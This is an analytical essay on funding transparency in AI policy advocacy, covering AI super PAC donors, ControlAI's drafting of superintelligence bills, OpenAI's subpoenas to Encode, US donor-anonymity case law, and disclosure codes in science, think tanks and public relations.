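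The network's April claim that it had raised more than $140 million looks weaker now. NDTV Profit describes that sum as committed money, and reports that Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October and said he wouldn't give again. Colleagues and political allies could confront both men because their names were in the filings, while Public First Action's unnamed donors faced no such pressure over the money spent to support Bores.

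Disclosing donors' names can still leave much unclear. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs. Perplexity, an AI company that is a federal contractor, gave its $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer. In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about payments out of the network. The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies that registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the allegation is right, the public knows who funded the advertisements but not who made them.

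The network also added a super PAC, Building the Future, which began advertising only in mid-October. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two arms of the network put $4.8 million into South Carolina's Senate race. Voters there couldn't check before the election whether Building the Future had raised new money of its own, because reports on donations in the last weeks of a campaign are due a month after the vote.

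OpenAI's relationship to Leading the Future is disputed. In June 2026 OpenAI said it neither directs Leading the Future nor has any view into its operations. A month earlier Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, Leading the Future's 501(c)(4) affiliate, had told Transformer that four entities funded him and "OpenAI is just one of them" (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded it or any of its affiliates, and OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

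The simplest explanation is that Leamer used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. The FEC filings list $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman and identify him as OpenAI's president, and Leamer said that Leading the Future funds his group. The Brockmans' money could then have reached Build American AI indirectly, which would make everyone's statement about the funding literally true. Leamer's claim that the corporate funders "have a say" is harder to reconcile with the denials. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, advised on setting up the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that he had picked one of its two leaders. OpenAI says he is no longer involved.

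The filings name the donor and the donor's employer, but they don't show whether an executive gave as a private citizen or on the company's behalf. Anthropic's staff have a clearer channel in AnthroPAC, which the company formed in April. Federal law caps employees' contributions to it at $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026), and the PAC gives directly to candidates.

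### Advertisements that don't mention AI

A super PAC has to identify itself in its campaign advertisements, but the names "Jobs and Democracy PAC" and "American Mission" wouldn't lead a viewer to think of AI.

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm promoted a candidate in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's super PACs also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. Each committee could still comply with the law, which requires it to report whom it supports but not why.

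Spending reports alone can also mislead readers about the candidates' views, because candidates don't always share their backers' aims. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, called for federal guardrails on AI after the election. Donalds endorsed the state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose.

### Who wrote the superintelligence bills?

Legislators can also benefit from outside work that has no price. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, with Representative Greg Casar, to ban the development of superintelligence. Five days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought forward a British one. TIME reported that day that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". WIRED also reported that ControlAI had written the British bill and that its US division had given input on the American one.

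The sponsors' press materials didn't identify who wrote the bills. Neither Parliament's page for the British bill nor Sanders's announcement of the American one mentioned ControlAI. Sobel thanked the group in the House of Commons "for its support with the Bill", so MPs who heard him knew it had been involved, but "support" understates its role, since it wrote the bill. ControlAI's part in the American bill was smaller, and the public learned of it from reporters.

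ControlAI openly wanted such a ban. In June Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who advises the group, had published the plan in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. He argued that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. The Trojan horse charge therefore doesn't fit the campaign, but legislators did lack a clear statement of who had written the clauses and who had paid for the work.

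Who wrote a bill matters most in its definitions, because a few words can decide which companies the law covers. The American bill's definitions are the basis for the complaint that it would favour closed companies such as Anthropic over open ones. That effect may be accidental, or it may follow from a real worry that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A co-sponsor who knew about Tallinn's stake in Anthropic could have asked why the definitions were written that way before signing.

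No general rule in Congress or the British Parliament requires a legislator to name an outside drafter. Outside drafting is an old practice and often useful, since backbench MPs have few staff and campaign groups know their subjects well. If ControlAI's American employees lobby enough to register, their reports should list the bills they worked on, but they don't have to disclose whether they wrote any of the wording. FARA might apply if they act under the direction of the British company, though registering as lobbyists would normally exempt them. Their organisation is a 501(c)(4), so it wouldn't have to name its donors in either case.

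AI companies also offer legislators text. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 proposing changes to the draft AI Act, and that the later text included some of the changes it requested. The paper argued that general-purpose systems like OpenAI's should not automatically count as high-risk. In the weeks before TIME's report, OpenAI's chief executive had been touring the world and calling for AI regulation. The public learned of the company's requests because TIME obtained the paper from the European Commission through a freedom of information request.

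## When do donors have good reason to stay anonymous?

American law lets many donors stay anonymous, partly by design. Since the civil rights movement, the Supreme Court has held that forcing a group to name its supporters can scare them away.

In 1956 Alabama sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), arguing that it had failed to register as an out-of-state corporation, and obtained a court order for the association's records. The NAACP handed over its charter, the names of all its directors and officers, and the number of its members in Alabama. It refused to name the ordinary members, and a state judge fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. The association had shown that when members' names had been made public in the past, people lost their jobs and received threats of violence. A list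 of ordinary members would not have helped Alabama decide whether the NAACP was doing business in the state, which was the reason it gave for needing the names.

The NAACP never claimed a right to keep its leaders' names secret. The Supreme Court declined to overrule a 1928 decision that let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership list, citing the Klan's record of violence and intimidation.

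*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) extended the protection to anonymous authors. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Court struck down the fine by seven votes to two. It reasoned that an unknown private citizen's name does little to help readers judge a leaflet. That reasoning applies much less to a well-known funder, because many readers would judge a campaign differently if they knew that Moskovitz or Andreessen had paid for it.

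### The test

The most important recent case is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities raising money in the state to give its attorney general the list of large donors they already gave the IRS. The state promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The foundation, part of the conservative network built by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, refused to comply, as did a conservative legal charity. They produced evidence that they and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and physical violence.

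The courts judge such rules by a test called exacting scrutiny. The government must have an important reason for wanting the names, and disclosure must be substantially related to that reason. The rule must also be narrowly tailored, meaning it should not demand far more than the government needs, though it doesn't have to be the least intrusive method. California's rule failed this last requirement. Preventing charity fraud is an important aim, but the state was collecting donors' names from tens of thousands of charities a year and hardly ever used them to begin an investigation.

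The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had required earlier challengers to show a real burden on their own supporters, and that many donors are happy to be known.

*Bonta* concerns what donor information a state may demand, even in confidence, and doesn't address what a charity ought to tell the public. A reporter who asks who paid for a campaign isn't forcing anyone to answer, and neither is a union that won't join a coalition until it knows.

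### Why election money is different

Courts apply the same test to election disclosure rules and usually uphold them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted three reasons for making campaigns name their donors: voters can better judge a candidate if they know who is paying, publicity discourages corruption, and officials need the records to enforce contribution limits. The Court upheld disclosure again in *Citizens United* (2010), by eight votes to one.

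*Buckley* also lets a minor party keep its donors secret if it shows a reasonable probability that naming them would expose them to threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private people. The Socialist Workers Party won this exemption in Ohio in 1982, with evidence of threatening calls, police harassment, gunshots at one of its offices and members who had lost their jobs. Citizens United made a similar argument and lost, because it had been disclosing donors for years and could not identify any case of retaliation.

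Justice Antonin Scalia made the strongest judicial case against anonymity in *Doe v. Reed* (2010). Opponents of a Washington State law on domestic partnerships had collected more than 137,000 signatures to force a referendum, and the sponsors wanted to keep the signers' names from the public. The Court ruled against them by eight votes to one, but said a particular group of signers might still win an exemption by proving a danger of harassment. Scalia rejected even that exemption, arguing that people who sign a referendum petition are taking part in making law and that Americans voted openly for much of their history. "Requiring people to stand up in public for their political acts fosters civic courage," he wrote. In his view, the state should punish threats and citizens should put up with harsh criticism. He had also dissented in *McIntyre*, partly because he thought people lie less when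 they have to sign their names.

Scalia's argument applies better to donations that fund work close to lawmaking than to those that fund research on model safety. ControlAI's funders, for example, have paid for staff to draft a bill and recruit its sponsors. The argument's weakness is that being named is riskier for some donors than for others. A billionaire may lose some friends over a public gift, while an engineer who gives $300 may worry about the next promotion.

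### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask several of its critics who funded them. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued to stop it from loosening its non-profit parent's control over it. In April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims that described his offer to buy the company as a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop his attacks. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's submission to the court, that supported some of Musk's arguments.

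That August, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Encode also received a subpoena. It was then working on SB 53, a California bill, still before the legislature, that would require developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

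thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces the nine requests for documents. Several dealt with Musk: whether he had helped to found Encode, given it money, or had a hand in an open letter to OpenAI. Two also asked about contacts with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. But the fifth request asked for every one of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each gift. The sixth covered all documents about OpenAI's governance, and the seventh covered all documents and communications about SB 53, with or without a connection to Musk.

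Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to support Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon called the subpoena routine, and said that lawyers ask for "all" documents at the start and then negotiate the list down. OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary argued for disclosure more sharply in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She accused the groups of dodging the question of who paid them, and wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors.

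Calvin replied that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate people who supported a bill it disliked. He conceded that a subpoena limited to Musk, sent to Encode's office, might have been in good faith. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that received a nearly identical demand, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

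The recipients have the stronger argument about the subpoenas' scope. The lawyer Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that Encode's brief already included funding information, and that three other subpoenaed groups had filed no brief in Musk's case. All of them had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page isn't neutral, since he had worked with several of these groups, but anyone can check which groups filed a brief. OpenAI also suspected that one critical group was connected to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple behind the company said they had named it after the street.

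Yet O'Leary's question about competitors was fair. Two of Encode's past or present backers, Tallinn and the Omidyar Network, had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Neither investment shows that Anthropic directed Encode's work. Outsiders can find both investments without a subpoena, but Encode could have answered O'Leary by listing them on its website. OpenAI also had some reason to be interested in the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode and received $10 million from Musk in 2015, though Buterin has since given it far more.

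### Could OpenAI have forced an answer?

A subpoena in a private lawsuit raises the same constitutional problem as a state's demand, because a court enforces it. Alabama's demand to the NAACP also came during a lawsuit. The federal appeals court that covers California held in 2010 that a litigant who wants a campaign's internal communications must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored.

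The request about Musk's gifts to Encode would probably have passed, since OpenAI had accused him of running a campaign against the company. The request for the names of all Encode's funders probably would not have passed, because most of them had no connection with Musk, just as most NAACP members had no connection with Alabama's registration law. The request for everything about SB 53 was even harder to defend, and it could have exposed any employees of AI companies who had spoken to Encode in confidence about the bill, which protected whistleblowers.

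No judge seems to have decided the point. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon said discovery, the stage at which parties demand evidence from each other, had closed with most of the company's questions unanswered. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiry into Musk's offer and Meta's role in it, but that ruling dealt with the main parties' dispute, not Encode's donors. PBS reported that a judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 after a jury found he had filed it too late. Musk said he would appeal.

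The subpoenas may have had an effect anyway. Encode had three full-time employees, and even refusing a subpoena means paying lawyers. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder that belonged to a coalition scrutinising the restructuring. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own advisory commission on philanthropy, called the subpoenas "distressing" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). But PICO California, a member of the same coalition, later accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation, said the grant carried no unusual limits on advocacy and planned to stay in the coalition. The grant is hard to reconcile with a general policy of punishing critics.

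Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI's own conduct also weakens its appeal to transparency. Five months after the deputy's visit, its lawyers set up the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose website did not mention OpenAI.

### The White House memo and the IRS inquiries

A government can do more to a donor than a litigant can. The White House memo of September 2026 called effective altruism catastrophist and sectarian and, according to AFP, accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to EA's interest in animal welfare. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of the president saluting. Yáñez-Richards reported that Trump himself called the danger from AI a hoax and alleged a conspiracy against data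 centres that helps China. The same article named Moskovitz and Tallinn among the movement's patrons.

As AFP and Yáñez-Richards describe it, the memo attacks a set of ideas. Neither reports that it ordered an investigation, a tax audit or the loss of a contract. A donor who reads it has reason to expect insults, and perhaps to wonder whether such measures will follow.

The IRS has reportedly taken action, but against other groups. Truthout (2026), a left-wing outlet relaying The New York Times, reported that an internal memo showed at least four criminal investigations into left-wing organisations. The investigations followed a September 2025 presidential directive on domestic terrorism and political violence. IRS officials also reviewed the finances of people who had protested outside an immigration jail in New Jersey, including their Venmo payment records, and of organisations the administration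 believed had funded the protests. The memo doesn't include the names of the organisations under criminal investigation or the reasons for the inquiries. The report doesn't mention AI, so it isn't evidence that the IRS is investigating AI safety donors.

The Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum* explains that the directive lets the attorney general recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations, and that she sent prosecutors instructions for carrying it out that December. The episode matters to AI donors because it shows that this administration is willing to trace a cause's money. It also shows that anonymity gives donors only limited protection. A charity that leaves its large donors off the public copy of its tax return hides them from neighbours and reporters but not from tax investigators. A donor to a 501(c)(4) gets more protection, though investigators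 can still look for the payment.

### Who has something to fear?

Fear of reprisal is different from fear of being taken less seriously. The NAACP's members feared losing their jobs or being attacked. A funder who worries that a Republican legislator will read a bill more sceptically after learning of a link to effective altruism is afraid that the legislator will use the information, and the main reason for disclosing it is to let legislators do so.

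Employees of AI companies have one of the better claims to privacy. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Giving money to a group that campaigns against one's employer is riskier. The risk varies by company. An Anthropic engineer who gives to Public First Action is supporting a group that Anthropic funds, while an OpenAI engineer who does so might annoy the company's president. California law forbids employers to punish workers for their political activities, but an employee who misses a promotion will struggle to prove that a donation was the reason. As with McIntyre's leaflet, the public learns very little from the name of an unknown engineer, and it would learn more from the total that a group receives from lab employees.

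American election law requires a super PAC to name an engineer who gives it $250, but can let someone who gives $10 million through a 501(c)(4) stay anonymous.

Donors who also support immigrant groups or protest movements may have grounds for fear that have little to do with AI. Foreign citizens living in the United States may too, because the government can revoke a visa much more easily than it can prosecute a citizen for a gift.

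The largest AI safety donors have a weaker case for anonymity. Tallinn's fund publishes its grants, and Moskovitz has been the best-known name behind Coefficient Giving for years. Their opponents already know who they are, so concealing the next grant would do little to protect them and would leave the people their grantees lobby with less information. Their position resembles that of Citizens United, which had disclosed for years without reprisals it could point to. If the administration's hostility turned into audits or prosecutions, a donor who could document such harm would have an argument that Tallinn and Moskovitz lack today. They could still reasonably withhold the name of a particular recipient who faced threats. *Bonta* would also still help them resist a state that demanded donor lists without a good reason, whatever they publish.

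Some of the people most exposed to scrutiny also seem to favour openness. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up rather than retreat, because "people are curious to learn about us now".

The same standard must apply to safety donors and industry donors. Someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, so both sides have reason to fear violence. But the criticism that Greg Brockman and Ron Conway faced over their gifts to Leading the Future was an ordinary part of public politics that Scalia thought citizens should bear. If such criticism justified secrecy, it would also justify hiding who paid for Build American AI's influencer videos about China.

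## What do science, think tanks and public relations expect, and do AI risk groups comply?

The court rulings on donor lists limit what a government can force a group to reveal, but a profession can still ask more of its members. Medical editors, conference organisers and public relations associations have written disclosure rules, and an outside project rates think tanks on disclosure. AI risk advocates often work in these fields or rely on their authority. A legislator, for example, listens to a researcher about dangerous models partly because the researcher is a scientist.

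### Journals and conferences

Medicine has the most detailed rules, because drug companies pay for many of the studies that doctors rely on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors of general medical journals, publishes a disclosure form that every author of a paper fills in. Authors declare all support for the work itself, with no time limit. For the previous 36 months, they also declare related grants, consulting and lecture fees, payment for expert testimony, travel money, patents and shares. The form also covers leadership roles, paid or unpaid, in other boards, societies and advocacy groups. A scientist who sat unpaid on the Future of Life Institute's board would have to list that role when she submitted a related paper.

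The article itself must name the sponsors and explain what part they played in designing the study, analysing the data and writing it up. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* explains that readers must be able to judge for themselves whether a tie matters, and that a perceived conflict can damage trust as much as a real one. Financial conflicts are the easiest to identify, but the editors add that personal rivalries and "intellectual beliefs" may also be conflicts, or look like them. The disclosure form has no separate line for beliefs, so an author who wanted to declare one would have to use the catch-all for other interests at the end.

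ICMJE member journals require the form, and the editors treat deliberate omissions from it as misconduct, as they do inventing data. According to ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), many other journals follow the rules voluntarily, but the committee has "no authority to monitor or enforce" this. In May 2025 ICMJE stopped keeping its list of journals that say they follow the rules.

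In January, ICMJE (2026) added a rule that authors should not list funders that contributed nothing to the work, because doing so would mislead readers. Advocacy groups could learn from this, since a long list of respectable foundations can hide the one that paid for a particular campaign.

Most AI research appears at conferences, which have looser rules. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors whose papers are accepted must disclose third-party support for the work during the 36 months before submission, including donated hardware and computing time. They must also disclose financial relationships, however small the sum, with any organisation that might seem to have influenced the paper. But NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* lets authors leave out their main affiliation if they have already listed it. Its examples of financial relationships include jobs,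 lecture fees and travel support but not shares, and it doesn't cover unpaid posts in campaign groups. So a paper by an OpenAI employee will show the employer but probably not whether the author has a stake in the company or how large it is.

Authors add the statement only after acceptance, so reviewers do not see it. NeurIPS gives no procedure for checking the statement, but it does have one for reviewers' personal conflicts. If the organisers doubt that a conflict a reviewer has declared privately is real, the 2026 handbook lets them ask an ethics committee to look into it.

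Epoch did not credit OpenAI when it released FrontierMath, which would have breached either set of rules if the announcement had been a published paper. These rules cover only published papers, which is their main limit for AI risk advocacy. A researcher can include a full funding statement in a paper and then sign an open letter or brief a senator without one.

### Think tanks

Think tanks have no equivalent of the Society of Professional Journalists' standard code, as On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* points out. But Transparify, a small project started with money from the Think Tank Fund, awards them up to five stars for what they publish about their funding on their websites.

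A think tank gets no stars if it discloses no relevant information, and one if it names a few donors unsystematically. It gets two if it lists all or many donors with little or no financial information, and three if it sorts donors into two or three broad funding bands. To get four, it must sort everyone who gave more than $5,000 into at least four narrower bands, and anonymous donors may make up no more than 15%. To get five, it must list every donor and show how much money went to which project. Two raters check each website separately, an adjudicator settles disagreements, and the director sees the score before publication.

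Transparify can pressure think tanks only by embarrassing them, but that seems to have had some effect. *Featured Five-Star Transparency*, a collection of its posts, counts 25 transparent think tanks in 2013 and 92 in 2018, out of more than 200 it had ever rated. Some of the rise may come from a larger sample, and from think tanks that improved their websites and then asked for a new score. In 2017 Transparify created a "deceptive" category for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, whose website disclosed some funding but left out its largest donor.

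Small organisations have little excuse for a low score. Transparify says an organisation should already have the figures in its internal accounts, and formatting them for the web typically takes two or three hours.

The rating covers only money, so a think tank could earn five stars without disclosing what it hopes to achieve. It also ignores whether donors disclose where their own money comes from. Horizon could list exact sums from the two managers of donor-advised funds that supplied up to $14 million of its funding, and readers would still not know who originally gave the money.

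Most American think tanks do worse than the rating asks. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, cites a survey in which 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. beSpacific's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* reports that about 40% of the 75 leading US foreign policy think tanks in the institute's own tracker disclose no donors. Quincy argues for less military spending and uses these figures against rival think tanks, but anyone can check whether a website lists donors. The institute adds that think tank witnesses don't commonly disclose funding conflicts when they testify to Congress, and that journalists don't commonly mention them when they interview an analyst.

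### Public relations

Of these professions, only public relations has codes that deal directly with front groups. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) tells members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent and to disclose any shares they own in a client's company. PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession* gives examples of improper conduct, such as running a letter-writing campaign to legislators for an undisclosed interest group and paying people to pose as volunteers at public hearings. Another PRSA advisory extends the disclosure duty to everyone in the chain of payment.

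The code would have required the sponsor, the agency and each influencer in Build American AI's campaign to disclose the payment, but it binds only the society's members.

A second advisory, PRSA's *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (2004, revised 2008), covers goals as well as money. It condemns "deceptive or misleading descriptions of goals", even when the work is legal. One of its invented examples is a National Association for School Safety that actually campaigns for gun control, which is very close to the Trojan horse charge. A "children's online safety" group whose real purpose was to stop superintelligence would clearly violate that standard.

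The advisory is less helpful in harder cases. It also lists as improper a group called Citizens for Justice in the Workplace that seeks a higher minimum wage, although many people would call that name a fair description. Names like Public First Action and Leading the Future are less informative to voters. The name of ControlAI's Campaign to Ban Deepfakes accurately described its aim, so any breach would have to be in what its organisers left out.

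The International Public Relations Association (IPRA) has a narrower rule. Article 10 of its *Code of Conduct* (2011) forbids members to create or use an organisation that serves "an announced cause but which actually serves an undisclosed interest". On a natural reading, this rules out a group whose announced cause is a pretence but allows one that sincerely pursues its cause for an additional, undisclosed reason. OpenAI's Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is a harder case. It may have served children, but it also served OpenAI, which had lawsuits to defend and wasn't named on the coalition's website.

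In Britain, the trade body PRCA (2025) requires members to declare relevant interests to the people they deal with. They must also state the source of the information they distribute, or at least make it easy to identify. Passive disclosure is enough for the second rule if a reasonable person who looked would find the source, but the coalition's website did not meet even that standard.

Enforcement is weak, especially in the United States. PRSA states in its code that it has eliminated the "emphasis on enforcement". It keeps the right to expel members convicted by a court or sanctioned by a government agency for conduct that breaks the code, but this does not cover members who run legal front groups. A writer on the PRSA blog could recall only one member the society had moved to expel, a convicted felon who resigned first.

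IPRA members agree to accept its disciplinary procedures, and PRCA members must report serious breaches by others. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), another British body, promises to discipline any member who takes part in astroturfing. It repeated this promise after The Guardian reported that CTF Partners, the lobbying firm of the political strategist Lynton Crosby, had used unbranded Facebook news pages to help clients. But CIPR's *Alleged CTF practices 'do not represent professional lobbying'* also noted that the firm employed none of its members, so CIPR could not discipline anyone there.

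### Should experts declare their values and goals?

The medical editors' remark about intellectual beliefs relates to a longer dispute over whether beliefs count as conflicts of interest. Unlike shares, beliefs can't be sold, and anyone who has studied a subject for years will have some, so if every belief counted as a conflict, every expert would have one. But two scientists with the same data and no financial ties may give opposite advice because they want different things, and a listener who knows only about their funding won't understand why.

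The American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles that a scientist can take in public life in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and stays out of politics. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out the available options and their consequences so that others can choose. Pielke thought all four roles legitimate, but he objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which someone argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

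Stealth advocacy typically relies on a phrase like "the science shows that we must act". If a study finds that a model deceived its testers in a third of trials, whether the government should license such models still depends on how one values safety, cheap technology and freedom from regulation. A scientist who leaves out those values presents a preference as a finding. In Pielke's view this harms science as well as politics, because opponents of the policy have to attack the evidence, the only argument the advocate has offered, and the public eventually comes to see scientific claims as political moves.

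Pielke's concept of stealth advocacy doesn't fit most of the campaigns that critics have accused. ControlAI never claimed to be neutral about deepfakes, and Fiefia's allies openly asked for votes. The critics accused them of hiding a reason for their advocacy, whereas a stealth advocate hides the advocacy itself. Pielke's warning applies better to organizations that promise neutrality, such as Horizon, which says it takes no policy positions, and to technical researchers who brief officials. It would be stealth advocacy if a funder's preferences shaped what a supposedly neutral adviser told a senator, but nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow did this.

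In *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (2014), Kevin Elliott, a philosopher, and David Resnik, a bioethicist at a US government health institute, argued that scientists should declare their values. They were writing about a dispute over chemicals that disrupt hormones, in which groups of scientists publicly attacked each other's objectivity while the European Commission considered how to regulate the chemicals. Elliott and Resnik argued that neither side could have kept values out. When evidence is inconclusive, a scientist who advises a regulator must decide how much evidence is enough, which means weighing the harm of banning a safe chemical against the harm of allowing a dangerous one. Research on bias also suggests that financial, political and personal interests influence scientists without their noticing. Hiding those interests and values may therefore damage both objectivity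 and trust, so it is better to be open about them.

Experts who agree on the probability of an AI disaster can still disagree about regulation because they value the damage differently. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a particular disaster. An expert who puts the damage at $1 trillion should support the rule once the disaster's probability passes 1%, while one who puts it at $100 billion should wait until it passes 10%. If both estimate the probability at 3%, they would give a legislator opposite advice. An expert who thinks the disaster could end humanity, and who counts the loss of all future generations, would support the rule at a far smaller probability. A legislator who hears only "the risk justifies regulation" cannot tell whether the expert has alarming evidence or an unusually low threshold for regulating, unless the expert also discloses the value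 judgment behind the advice.

The main objection to transparency comes from the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication: Against Transparency, Openness, Sincerity and Honesty* (2018). He argues that most of us can't check scientific claims and have to rely on whether a body of experts has tested them properly. Many people also wrongly imagine that good science is free of rivalry, informal judgment and politics. If scientists let these people see everything, they will decide that something is wrong and stop believing claims that are true. His example is the emails that hackers took from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009, which looked damning to many outsiders although inquiries found no fabricated data.

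The argument also applies to funding. Suppose a laboratory funded by Coefficient Giving finds that a model lies to its testers, and the result is sound. A Republican aide who has read that effective altruists are a doomsday sect sees the funding line and dismisses the paper. Because of the disclosure, he rejects a result he had good reason to believe. How often this happens is partly an empirical question, and experiments on scientists who declare their values have given mixed results.

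John's argument is strongest where experts have tested a claim well and largely agree on it. That describes the basic findings of climate science much better than forecasts of extinction from AI, about which informed people differ enormously. A legislator who trusts such a forecast without asking where it comes from isn't relying on settled knowledge, so disclosure would destroy less warranted trust. Someone also has to decide which audiences can cope with the facts, and that person usually works for the cause that disclosure would hurt. OpenAI could have used the same reasoning to justify keeping its name off the coalition's website, by arguing that parents would unfairly dismiss good proposals. The problem in the aide's case can also be remedied without concealment, by having a laboratory with other funders repeat the test.

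### What eleven organisations publish

These codes don't bind most AI campaigners, but they suggest some simple questions to ask about any group. The table gives the answers for eleven organisations in late 2026, based mainly on their own pages. "Not established" means the evidence doesn't settle the point, so it isn't a criticism of the organisation.

| Organisation | Names its funders | Gives amounts | States a policy on conflicts or gifts | States concern with extinction on its main pages |
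| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Not on its About page | Not on its About page | Not established | Yes |
| Encode | Yes, many of them | No | Refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and frontier AI executives | Not established |
| Secure AI Project | No | No | Not established | Not established |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Not established | Not established | None published on gifts from AI companies' staff | Not established |
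| Future of Life Institute | Its largest donor | In its accounts | Takes no money from AI companies | Not established |
| Horizon | Not in its call for fellows | Not in its call for fellows | Refuses money meant to steer policy | Not established |
| Irreplaceable | No | No | Not established | Yes |
| Tarbell Center | Yes | In broad ranges | Takes no personal gifts from frontier companies' staff | Not established |
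| Epoch AI | Yes, from $70,000 | Yes, with dates | Not established | Not established |
| CFG | At least one | Not established | Limits government and corporate money; takes none from parties | Not established |
| Build American AI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not applicable |

Epoch and Tarbell don't campaign, but AI safety donors support both. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a think tank in Brussels. Build American AI is on the industry side, so its relevant aim is to prevent strict AI laws.

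Five of the eleven name at least some of their donors, which is roughly what one would expect of American think tanks. Transparify would consider this weak disclosure. By its criteria, Encode would probably get two stars, because it lists many funders but no amounts.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page is the most informative of those in the table. It lists each of Coefficient Giving's gifts, including $2.74 million for a tracker of data centres and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. That last gift is almost exactly a third of the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving has announced, so it looks like the first of three equal payments. Readers can check Epoch's page against the funder's. But Epoch would miss four stars on a strict reading, because it doesn't list donors who gave between $5,000 and $70,000.

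When a group doesn't publish the amounts of its grants, its funders sometimes do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, publishes a table of its grants. Its 2025 announcement listed grants from Jaan Tallinn, but many entries for 2026 name both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz and show two sums, apparently one for each donor. The entry for the website AISafety.com shows $29,000 and $121,000. A charity that lists "the Survival and Flourishing Fund" among its supporters may now be receiving money from Moskovitz as well, and readers who think of the fund as Tallinn's would miss this.

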